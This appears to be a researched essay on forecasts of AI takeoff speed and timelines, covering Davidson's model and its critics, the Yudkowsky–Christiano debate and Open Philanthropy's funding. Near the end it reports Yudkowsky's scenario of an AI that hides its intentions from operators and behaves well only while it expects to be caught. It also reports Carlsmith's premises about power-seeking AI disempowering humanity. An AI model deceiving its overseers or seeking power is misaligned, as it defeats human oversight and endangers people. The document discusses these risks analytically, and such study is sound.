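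Together, the components add about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share of chips is rising and about 0.4 afterwards. Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude, and developers cover one by using ten times as large a share of the world's chips for a single training run. The other three have to come from software, cheaper chips and higher world spending. At about 0.4 a year, that takes 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 years, which Davidson rounded to eight. If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, takeoff would last two or three years, because the larger share of chips would cover half the gap.

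### How automation speeds up research

In the eight-year case, it is as if developers only ever used their AI systems for demonstrations. The Full Takeoff Model, the economic simulation at the centre of the report, puts those systems to work. It repeats the same steps for each short interval of time:

1. Multiply software, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
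2. Use that figure to work out what fraction of tasks AI can perform, and check that there are enough chips to run it.
3. Calculate how much people, AI systems and machines together produce, both in research and in the wider economy.
4. Update software, hardware and spending, and start again.

For step 3, Davidson used a production function, an equation that relates output to the amount of work done on each task. Suppose AI automates a fraction *x* of tasks. The people who used to do them move to the tasks that remain, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *x*) times as much labour. If AI raises the work done on the automated tasks by only the same factor, total output also rises by that factor, which is the lower bound.

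AI might do far more than keep pace, since developers can run many copies. How much the extra work helps depends on how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. With Davidson's best guess about this, and ignoring machines, the production function is:

Output = (1 ÷ the average of 1/√*y* over all tasks)²

Here *y* is the amount of work done on each task, and everything starts at 1. If AI does unlimited amounts of half the tasks, 1/√*y* falls to zero for those. People double their work on the other half, where 1/√*y* falls to about 0.71. The average across all tasks is then about 0.35, which makes output eight times higher. If AI does a fraction *x* of the tasks, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *x*)³.

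| Share of tasks automated | Lower bound, 1/(1 − *x*) | Upper bound, 1/(1 − *x*)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Even unlimited AI labour on a fifth of tasks doesn't quite double output, because the other four fifths still limit it. Most of the acceleration comes late in takeoff.

The same equation covers research, which Davidson expected AI to automate sooner. AI research involves a lot of programming and little handling of physical objects, and the researchers would be automating work they know well. By the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already have automated 40% of AI research tasks. Davidson's post puts the resulting speed-up at about 1.8 times, or 1.3 times if AI has automated only 20% of research. Both figures are much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one.

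The need for machines and equipment limits the gains further, since neither people nor AI can do the work that equipment does. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold, but would make hardware research about 100 times as productive. In software research, a shortage of chips for running experiments limits the gains in the same way.

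### From eight years to three

The estimate changed several times as Davidson added detail.

| Version | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple case, human investment only | About 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, human investment only | About 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation | About 5 years |
| Simulations, which have a smaller median gap | About 4 years |
| Simulations in which AI research may be easier to automate | About 3 years |

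The rise to 12 years comes from obstacles that the simple case leaves out. For example, chip factories need upgrading before they can produce new designs, and research teams duplicate each other's work. Automation then makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster, the largest single change in the table.

Davidson got from five years to three by running 10,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. Some combinations were impossible, because if AGI is fairly easy to train and the gap is very large, AI should already have been doing a large part of the world's work. He redrew any combination that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The last one-year reduction came from simulations in which AI research was easier to automate than other work.

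The table below shows the simulation results. For example, takeoff in the general economy had a 10% chance of lasting less than 0.8 years. The percentages assume that AI reaches full automation by 2100.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Simulations, general economy | Simulations, AI research | Davidson's own view, general economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 2.2 years | 0.8 years |
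| 50% | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 9.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 14.6 years | 20 years |

Davidson's own distribution is wider than the model's at both ends. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a jump that the model can't represent. He gave about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He also expected takeoff to last about 30% longer in general, since organisations take time to adopt new systems, reassign staff and gather data. He described these probabilities as "massively in flux".

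The model's most important input is the amount of compute needed to train AGI. When Davidson lowered his median estimate of it from about 10³⁶ FLOP to 10³¹, the median takeoff time fell to 1.7 years and the median date for full automation moved to late 2033. If AGI is easy to train, the compute gap can't be very large, and developers can cross much of it by buying a larger share of the world's chips.

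In the simulations, the world economy speeds up well before AI can do everything. The median doubling time for world output is 21 years when full automation is ten years away, 8.4 years when it is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away. Davidson pointed out that these growth rates are probably too high because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

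Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. The full report adapts his test by using the ratio of each doubling time to the next, and calls takeoff fast if the ratio is 4 or more and slow if it is 2 or less. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of the ratios would be 3 or 4, at or near the threshold for a fast takeoff, and that later ones would settle slightly below 2.

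### AGI dates and superintelligence

The model also forecasts when AGI will arrive. Its median is 2043, whereas Davidson got 2053 using Cotra's method with the same distribution of training requirements. In his best-guess scenario, about six years of the difference between the two methods come from the help that early AI systems give to research and the economy, and another two come from faster growth in spending.

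Davidson also assumed that developers could make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI "think" for longer. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimated that this could bring AGI forward by about five years, because so many chips would be available to run the finished systems. A four-month training run of 10³⁶ FLOP would use chips performing about 10²⁹ FLOP per second. If running one AGI takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, those chips could run 10 trillion copies.

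This abundance is also why Davidson expected superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, less than a year after AGI unless people deliberately held back. Human researchers were already doubling the efficiency of algorithms in general about once a year, though he assumed a slower rate for progress towards AGI. AGI would increase the labour available for that research more than tenfold, and the first doubling afterwards might take a month or less. He noted that progress could slow down if ideas became much harder to find, or if researchers had to wait for expensive experiments and training runs lasting months, but he did not expect this to delay superintelligence beyond a year.

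### The external review

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer who closely follows machine-learning research assessed a draft of Davidson's report. The reviewer thought it was close to the best this kind of analysis could achieve, but compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity. Some of the reviewer's objections imply a slower takeoff than Davidson forecast, and others imply a faster one.

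The most serious objection concerns the gap in difficulty between the easiest valuable task for AI and the hardest. The reviewer suggested picturing all intellectual work as a landscape in which height stands for difficulty and AI progress is a rising tide. The gap is then the height of the highest peak above the lowest valley. Evidence from brain size and IQ leaves out most of this variation, because tasks that are equally hard for people can differ greatly in difficulty for machines. That evidence can therefore only set a lower bound on the gap.

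Davidson appeared to average such figures with the rest of his evidence, and the reviewer objected that lower bounds should not be averaged. If one argument shows that a wall is at least two metres high and another shows that it is at least five, the wall is at least five metres high, not the average of three and a half. The reviewer thought one of the better arguments was that future language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less training than other benchmarks would need. The real economy is more varied than a set of language tests, so the gap there could be wider. If it were six orders of magnitude, the simple calculation with human investment alone would give about 12 years instead of eight.

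Davidson conceded part of this. He wrote in his post that most of the evidence for a small gap treats intelligence as a single scale and ignores the possibility that AI is much better at some tasks than others. But the published summary kept the estimate of four. He also listed, as evidence for a slow takeoff, AI Impacts' finding that AI took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts. One of his answers was that only the best players earn a living from these games, and AI crossed that narrower range of skill much faster.

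Another objection was about how algorithms and computing power combine. In Davidson's model, doubling an algorithm's efficiency has the same effect as doubling the computing power, however large the training run. The reviewer cited a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that compared transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, with an older type called LSTMs. The transformers' advantage grew with scale. The fitted curves imply that at 10²⁴ FLOP a transformer matches an LSTM trained with about ten times as much computation, and at 10³⁶ FLOP it matches one trained with about 1,400 times as much.

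A forecaster who measured the advantage at the smaller size would therefore underestimate it at the larger one by a factor of about 150. Three such advances before AGI would compound the error to a factor of several million. This calculation is speculative because it extends curves from one pair of architectures across 12 orders of magnitude. But it challenges the whole framework's assumption that an algorithm's value doesn't depend on the size of the training run. If it does, effective compute is a less useful measure.

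The reviewer also thought that new techniques might bring AI to full automation within a few years. One example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Measures of how efficiently an algorithm trains don't capture such gains. The draft had disabled the tradeoff between training and thinking time, and the reviewer urged Davidson to enable it. The published version includes it. This addresses part of the objection, but the model still doesn't account for a sudden new technique.

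Davidson tried to account for delays in adopting AI by assuming a smaller gap. The reviewer doubted that this works near the end of takeoff, when software may improve faster and faster. Runaway growth requires the delay between inventing something and using it to shrink towards zero, and assuming a smaller gap doesn't show that it will.

Finally, nobody had validated the model. The reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, or identifying surprising predictions that could be checked by about 2027. The model was re-run with newer data in 2025.

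### Why a smaller gap can delay AGI

A smaller gap shortens takeoff but can also delay AGI. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI that can perform 20% of tasks needs 10³² FLOP. If the gap is two, that AI needs 10³⁴, so it arrives later and starts helping with research later. When Davidson kept the difficulty of AGI fixed, shortening takeoff by two years delayed AGI by three years. The reviewer found this counterintuitive and asked him to flag it wherever it came up.

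The logic is sound if nothing else changes, but a related result is harder to defend. If AGI turned out to be 1,000 times harder to train than we thought, while AI that can perform 20% of tasks was as hard as before, the model would bring the "wake-up" forward by about 2.5 years. A critic who examined the code found that this happens because the model spaces all the milestones, including those below 20%, according to the size of the gap.

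| Tasks AI can perform | AGI at 10³⁶ FLOP, gap of 4 orders | AGI at 10³⁹ FLOP, gap of 7 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |

Widening the gap above 20% also widens the spacing below it, which makes the first few tasks about ten times easier to automate. Davidson argued in defence that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20%, they probably are below it too. That may be true, but the model assumes it without much evidence. If the code instead keeps the early milestones fixed, the "wake-up" date doesn't change in this example, and takeoff lasts about 11 years instead of 8.6.

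The critic also disputed Davidson's general claim that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI if the difficulty of AGI stays the same, arguing that whatever makes takeoff slow could also delay AGI. For instance, if AI is hard to fit into existing work, the tasks it can't do will hold research back more, and long thinking times may cost too much to be practical. With a gap of seven orders of magnitude, stronger bottlenecks and no option to replace training with thinking time, the model produces both a slower takeoff and a later AGI. Davidson's claim follows from changing one input at a time, but in reality the inputs may change together.

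### Kannegieter's case for later dates

Trent Kannegieter presented a critique of the report to Davidson and published it with his encouragement as *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*. Kannegieter accepted the feedback loop but gave five reasons to expect AGI later. Two are problems that more computing power may not fix. Training data could get worse as AI-generated text fills the internet and copyright lawsuits restrict what developers can use. In 2023 he also saw no evidence that language models could reason abstractly, which he thought would require new breakthroughs. Davidson replied that AI-generated data might turn out better than random internet text, and that abstract reasoning might come with scale. He agreed that new algorithms could still be necessary and could cause significant delays.

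Kannegieter also argued that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, would delay progress by about 20 months. He objected to the economic assumptions too, arguing that automation would raise output less than the model implies and so leave less money for research. Davidson admitted that his assumptions about output were "aggressive and unrealistic", but thought the share of output invested in AI matters much more than total output. The model assumes growth rates for investment before and after the "wake-up", without explaining why people invest. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, better represents how developers earn money from automation and invest it in chip factories.

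Finally, Kannegieter argued that research teams waste more effort when many work on the same problem at once. In the model, an exponent called the parallelisation penalty controls this. At Davidson's value of 0.7, doubling the research effort produces about 1.6 times as much progress. When Kannegieter lowered the exponent to 0.1, the best-guess date for full automation moved from 2040 to 2045. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried the same change with his own preferred settings and got a delay of three years.

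An exponent of 0.1 is extreme, since doubling the effort yields only 7% more progress. Kokotajlo also questioned whether the penalty should apply when AI makes each researcher faster without adding more researchers. Davidson similarly pointed out that developers could run fewer copies of an AGI at higher speed, which would avoid much of the duplication and make a large penalty less of an obstacle just as AGI arrives.

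## Do the models assume gradual progress or derive it?

The models assume gradual progress. Davidson's takeoff model assumes that AI improves continuously as research accumulates, and he used it to calculate how many years the improvement would take. Cotra's report depends little on this assumption, because it forecasts when developers can afford one very powerful system and mostly ignores the weaker systems before it. Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report in December 2021, before Davidson's came out, but much of his argument applies to both.

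### What goes in and what comes out

Davidson stated his main assumptions openly. The table separates them from the results.

| Claim in Davidson's model | Status |
|---|---|
| With enough compute, the algorithms of 2020 could have produced AGI | Assumed |
| Better algorithms only reduce the compute needed | Assumed |
| Capability rises continuously with research effort | Assumed |
| AGI comes from improving current methods, without a new paradigm | Assumed |
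| AGI needs about 10,000 times more effective compute than AI that can do 20% of tasks | Estimated from weak evidence, then entered |
| AI's help makes research and the economy accelerate | Calculated, given assumptions about automation |
| The rise from 20% to 100% takes about three years | Calculated |

The first assumption is less demanding than it sounds, because Davidson imagined giving the experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment with a vast amount of compute before the final training run. The second is stricter, because it implies that a new algorithm never achieves anything that the old ones couldn't have achieved with more compute.

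The model derives the length of takeoff, since its assumptions allow very different answers. Takeoff lasted less than 0.3 years in 1% of the simulations and more than 28 years in another 1%. But the model could not have produced discontinuous progress with any inputs.

Cotra's model has a single threshold, so a reader could accept all her numbers and still expect AI to be nearly useless one year and transformative the next. She did rely on gradualism at one point, when she doubted the lifetime anchor partly because it implied an abrupt jump in economic growth. She gave that anchor a weight of only 5%, so her view of takeoff speed made her forecast slightly later.

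### Months, but never a jump

Davidson's model can produce a very fast takeoff if AGI requires only slightly more effective compute than AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks. Early in takeoff, human investment alone raises effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so developers would cross a gap of half an order of magnitude in about nine months. At that rate, they would cross the gap in a day only if it were about 0.002 orders of magnitude, or 0.4% more effective compute. Even if AI had already made progress ten times faster, the gap could be no more than about 4.5%.

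A new method could also cause a sudden takeoff by getting far more out of the same chips. In Davidson's terms, software might become 10,000 times more efficient overnight, which would cross his entire best-guess gap. His formula for effective compute allows this, but his rule for software progress doesn't, because it ties progress to cumulative research spending.

When Davidson widened his own estimates to allow for such jumps, he gave a 3% chance to a takeoff shorter than 0.1 years, or about five weeks. That extra probability comes from his judgement, and the simulations can't test it.

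### Moravec and the 20-watt brain

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) as a fictional dialogue between himself, earlier forecasters and a character called OpenPhil. It begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that AI would match human intelligence around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach the brain's computing power. He had studied the retina to estimate that power, which he put at 10¹³ operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

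According to Yudkowsky, when AGI arrives depends on the available computing power, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first of these. In the dialogue, Moravec replies that even a thousandfold error about the brain would move his date by only ten years. Cotra's forecast is similarly insensitive to errors about the brain. This helps when a forecaster misestimates the relevant quantity, but Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind and left out the much larger amount needed to train one.

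Cotra corrected that omission, but Yudkowsky thought she had repeated the underlying mistake. In 1988, a programmer could write a chess program and run it with little or no training. Moravec could not have known that AI would come to depend on enormous training runs, and in Yudkowsky's view, a forecaster in 2020 knew just as little about the methods of 2040.

Yudkowsky then compared computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. They also use computation differently, and Yudkowsky thought that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

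This shows that equal resources don't guarantee equal ability, but it doesn't show that computation is as uninformative as power. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, showed insect-like abilities at around an insect's power consumption, and started to succeed at vision and speech as it came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thought computation had a record like this. Such a record is a good reason to measure progress in compute, but it doesn't establish how much compute human-level AI needs.

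Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. He found it impressive for a technology that nobody knew how to build, because most people at the time would have said human-level AI was nowhere near, and his own median in 2021 was around 2060. If AI arrives as early as Yudkowsky expects, the forecast will look even better. This weakens the use of Moravec as a cautionary tale, but one fairly close forecast is little evidence that his method works.

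### Thirty years away

Yudkowsky was also suspicious because the writer Charles Platt had observed that forecasters always put AI about thirty years in the future, and Cotra, writing in 2020, chose a median of 2050. Yudkowsky joked that her model must have enough adjustable settings to produce whatever date sounded reasonable.

Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit Platt's rule very well. The researcher Matthew Barnett fitted a line to them and also found that they fit poorly, though the fit improved when he dropped every prediction later than 2100. Without those predictions, the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

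In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander changed Cotra's settings. He altered the weights on the anchors, cut the limit on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and assumed slower economic growth and slower falls in the price of computing. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, which partly offset the other changes. The median date moved from 2052 to about 2065. This suggests the date is somewhat robust to changes in the settings, although it could move further if every change pushed it in the same direction.

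Alexander was also uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though the estimates behind them differed widely. There is an innocent explanation, since the model's trends move fast enough to turn very different requirements into similar dates. The agreement between anchors therefore isn't independent support for 2050.

### Would a new method bring AI sooner?

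Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was too late. He reasoned that as knowledge accumulates, the most efficient known way to build AGI should require less computation. In 1960, researchers with an unlimited computer might have had to rerun evolution, which would take perhaps 10⁴³ operations. Modern training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors, and by his account this had lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. He expected the next discoveries to bring it closer to the computation needed to run a single brain.

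Cotra's model already assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two or three years. Yudkowsky objected that this describes one approach needing less compute over time, whereas researchers switch to different approaches. He argued that if the assumption were right, the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo used. They could also have matched any AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much compute as that AI used.

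Both seem very unlikely. The winning entry in a 2007 round of Netflix's contest to predict film ratings combined 107 separate models. Its makers couldn't train one much larger model instead, because there was no standard way to turn that much extra computation into better predictions.

The backtest is good evidence against treating all algorithmic progress as a steady reduction in the computation AI needs, but it doesn't show that Cotra's date is too late. The switch to deep learning made AI need more computation than Moravec had expected. Alexander pointed out that Moravec's forecast was too early, so its failure doesn't easily support the claim that Cotra's was too late.

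The OpenPhil character in Yudkowsky's dialogue also argues that if Cotra's route to AGI would work, better methods can only make AGI arrive sooner. If the route wouldn't work, AGI might need more compute than she estimated, and nobody can say whether her estimate is too high or too low. Yudkowsky doubted that the route would work. He mostly suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3, though *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with being right about scaling.

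Yudkowsky granted the character's point and split his claim in two. The first claim was that one can learn very little about the date from biological estimates, and the second was that his own view of AI implied an earlier date. He may have been right about the second, but the first doesn't support it. He also declined to name a median year because he worried that putting his intuitions into numbers would make them worse.

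### A bound on the date

Karnofsky replied that most of the essay criticised an assumption Cotra hadn't made. Her report allows for other routes to transformative AI, including methods that don't descend from modern machine learning. She reasoned that by the time her route becomes affordable, somebody may already have taken it or found a cheaper one. She weighed this possibility against the possible causes of delay and treated her result as a rough central estimate.

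The date works as an upper bound only if at least one affordable route succeeds. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design was a strong contender, given decades of further work. One commenter on his reply doubted that compute was the main obstacle. GPT-3 could learn from text that people had already written, but nobody knows what data or training environments AGI would need. If developers don't have them, AGI could arrive long after the compute becomes affordable.

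Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by describing evolution and human research as two different paths through the space of possible designs, so the compute needed for one may not help estimate the compute needed for the other. The commenter argued that rerunning evolution would give an upper bound, but one too high to be useful, and that nobody knows how detailed the simulation would have to be. Karnofsky answered that even the evolution anchor implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. He added that a difference between two methods doesn't prove that the second needs more compute than the first. He was right about how upper bounds work, but this particular bound is unreliable because the required level of detail is uncertain.

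His defence weakens the case for gradual takeoff. Suppose Cotra's route becomes affordable in 2050, but a small team finds a far cheaper one in 2035 and overtakes everyone else within weeks. Her upper bound would hold, but takeoff would be sudden. The possibility of cheaper routes helps defend her date as a bound, but it undermines Davidson's model, in which developers stay on the measured route until the end.

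### Do new ideas wait for computing power?

Carl Shulman, whom Davidson thanked for many of the core ideas in his framework, offered a defence that bears on takeoff speed. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he noted that AI researchers' compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour applied to AI had grown by only a few. He therefore thought compute had driven more of the progress, partly by letting researchers run more experiments. Alexander summarised this as the view that new paradigms appear once there is enough compute for them. If so, there may be no powerful method that a small team could have found years earlier on cheap machines.

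The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked how this could be true when no realistic amount of compute would make a 1960s chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu, another researcher, answered that extra compute helps each algorithm within a certain range but very little beyond it, and that new algorithms matter mainly because they can use more compute. Kosoy found it suspicious that performance should follow one smooth curve across such different algorithms, and Xu's answer doesn't explain why it would.

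Christiano drew some evidence from chess by comparing a modern program with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. Modern software could have won that tournament with about one-fiftieth of the spending on compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. But the old software could not have reached the standard of 2015 by running on more hardware, so ideas seem much more important if the target is modern performance.

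The 1995 comparison favours gradualism. A fiftyfold saving is 1.7 orders of magnitude, so a team that received twenty years of chess ideas at once would cross less than half of Davidson's four-order gap. The 2015 comparison goes against his first assumption, because it shows that a field's old algorithms may not be enough at any realistic scale. The algorithms of 2020 may be different, since deep learning, unlike earlier methods, has kept improving with scale. But deep learning is only one family of algorithms, and its improvement with scale could stop.

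### Spaceships and solar panels

To illustrate Yudkowsky's objection, Alexander imagined a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist extrapolates the growth of ocean liners to estimate when a ship will be as big as the Moon. The trend is real, but spaceflight required rockets.

Alexander thought computation was a better candidate for the right measure, because it can partly replace knowledge. A program that searched every possible game of Go would play perfectly, but it would need an impossible amount of computation. Much of what we call insight is a way to avoid such searches. This is true in principle, but it helps a forecaster only if developers could plausibly obtain the computation that brute force requires.

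Christiano's comparison of natural and artificial devices, which Cotra had relied on, also swayed him. Natural devices usually perform better by a few orders of magnitude, so he thought forecasters could add that margin to their error bars. He admitted that the estimates ranged across five orders of magnitude and changed over time. Solar panels, for example, were several orders of magnitude worse than plants a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now.

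Another problem is that the comparison includes only artificial devices that engineers already know how to build. It can help estimate how efficient a working AI might be, but not when researchers will learn how to make one, which was the knowledge Moravec lacked.

Alexander wrote of Cotra's report that "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". The forecasts he already trusted were for the 2040s and 2060s, and hers fell in between. He found Yudkowsky's warnings about biological comparisons and unpredictable paradigm shifts persuasive. But Yudkowsky suggested only that AI would come earlier and gave no distribution of dates, so Alexander couldn't tell how far to move his own estimate.

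### The search for a bet

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find events they would predict differently, so that the outcomes might settle some of this dispute. They did this in a series of online conversations with Cotra, Shulman and others, which MIRI published. Christiano thought developers already had the basic technology for AGI in systems like GPT-3 and would steadily scale it up. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that the discovery would probably take people by surprise.

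The table gives some of the forecasts that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed in September.

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant | Revenue would start below about $10 million a year, then roughly double annually | He wouldn't be very surprised by five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two |
| Nvidia, the chip designer | It would lose its roughly tenfold markup and do worse than other companies exposed to AI | No counter-prediction |
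| Investment before the most powerful AI | Probably trillions of dollars | Regulation would hold back the profits needed to attract so much |
| Economic growth | AI would speed it up well before the end | About 5% a year until the end, though 10% clearly caused by AI would favour Christiano |

Christiano expected AI to eventually double the speed of AI research as a whole. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He argued that if a system could reach overwhelming ability in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have reached it first.

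Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 others, but keeps growing if the average is 1.001. This shows that a tiny change in a continuous input can have explosive effects, but the speed of the explosion also depends on how long each cycle takes. At 1.001, doubling takes nearly 700 cycles. Neutrons get through them almost instantly, but AI research may need weeks or months for each round of improvement, at least at first.

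Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about where a breakthrough would come from. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers and the builders of the first reactor worked outside the main areas of investment in transport and weapons. He expected the decisive AI to be a similarly odd prototype. Christiano replied that such surprises happen where few people have invested. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he attributed AlphaGo's rapid progress to the lack of earlier investment in Go. He argued that AGI would be different because so many companies would be competing to build it. His argument depends on those companies recognising the right approach, since heavy spending on AI in general won't prevent a surprise in a neglected part of the field.

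Cotra's view was similar to Christiano's. She gave a thumbs-up when Shulman said that AI had taken decades to pass human ability in many areas, and that he expected wildly accelerating progress but no single huge algorithmic leap when AGI arrives.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet because Yudkowsky's view allowed for almost any kind of progress before the final leap. Christiano complained that under one proposed bet Yudkowsky would not "get to win until doom". He also objected that Yudkowsky kept calling past advances surprises for gradualists without saying in advance what he expected. This objection is fair. Someone who thinks the path is unpredictable can reasonably decline to predict it, but then AlphaGo counts for much less as a success for that view.

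Yudkowsky sometimes treated ordinary news as evidence. In his later exchanges with Christiano, he noted one item in October as very slight support for Christiano. In November he cited EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, and said the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of current AI. The two eventually bet on how soon AI would succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The bet tests their expectations about AI progress but has little to do with whether one system will suddenly leave the rest of the world behind.

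### What is left to dispute if takeoff takes three years?

Davidson's central forecast is a three-year takeoff, with superintelligence within another year. Alexander's 2023 comparison with Mount Everest fits this forecast, because the progress is continuous but very steep.

A rise like this would give researchers a series of weaker systems to study, which Yudkowsky's most sudden scenarios would not. But the public might not notice the difference. Davidson's model measures what AI could do and leaves out the delay before people put it to use. If that delay is long, economic growth could stay fairly normal through much of a three-year takeoff, as Yudkowsky predicted, and then change abruptly.

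The systems might also change their behaviour abruptly while their abilities rose smoothly. Yudkowsky described an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators and behaves well because it expects to be caught. A slightly more capable AI, certain that it could hide everything, might misbehave. Experiments on the first could give false reassurance about the second.

Governments would have little time to respond, even if they saw what was happening. Yudkowsky observed that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that nearly all the remaining delay was bureaucratic. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law might get only one attempt to regulate AI during takeoff, and that law would be based on what the systems could do at the start.

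One developer could also pull far ahead without any sudden jump in progress. If software doubles in efficiency once a year, a three-month lead makes the leader's software about 19% more efficient than its rivals'. If it doubles every month, as Davidson thought it might soon after AGI, the same lead makes it eight times as efficient. Rivals might copy the leader's methods or own more chips, and Davidson's model can't be used to predict the outcome because it covers only the largest training run. A three-year takeoff would therefore not settle Hanson and Yudkowsky's original disagreement over whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world.

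## Did the forecasts decide which projects got money?

Open Philanthropy's beliefs about when transformative AI would arrive helped make AI one of its priorities, but there is little evidence that these beliefs decided which safety projects got money. In 2016, four years before Cotra's report, Karnofsky thought transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. This belief had the clearest effect, and it was a reason to act early. Yudkowsky, however, thinks Open Philanthropy's forecasts steered money away from people who saw the danger coming.

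### Yudkowsky's charge

In a December 2025 online post titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky asked people with inside knowledge to correct his account of Open Philanthropy's history. He believed that Open Philanthropy had put AI's arrival too far in the future and underestimated the danger, and that these beliefs controlled what it funded until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He made the same charge against effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with limited resources, and especially against its members in Oxford.

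Yudkowsky's charge is about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, not takeoff speed. The first belief he described was a median date for AGI at least 30 years away, which he took from Cotra's report. He recalled that the leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI even later. The second was a chance of 10% or less that AI would ruin humanity, and he gave Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% as an example. He also remembered Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the organisation's view. He took this to mean that MIRI should address its case to their premises if it wanted funding. He didn't name the staff or date the conversation. In 2024 Open Philanthropy wrote that it had no institutional view on AI.

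Yudkowsky said that to change his mind, someone would have to show that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the danger had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count staff disagreeing in conversation or forum posts, or public statements conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared the public statements to a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who, just as people start to notice the lifeboats, announces a 10% chance that it will sink as early as next week.

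### Carlsmith's estimate of the danger

Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build and afford AI that has advanced abilities and can plan and act on its own | 65% | 65% |
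| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making unsafe AI that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

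The 5% estimate combines forecasts of when such AI could be built and how dangerous it would be. Under the first premise, there is a 35% chance that nobody can build it by 2070. If developers can build it and have strong incentives to, the remaining four premises give a risk of about 10%.

Yudkowsky called the report a case of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". He argued that a forecaster can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. People hesitate to put any step close to 100%, so each extra step lowers the overall estimate. They also forget that if the early steps have happened, the later ones are probably more likely. And a list of steps can leave out other routes to the outcome.

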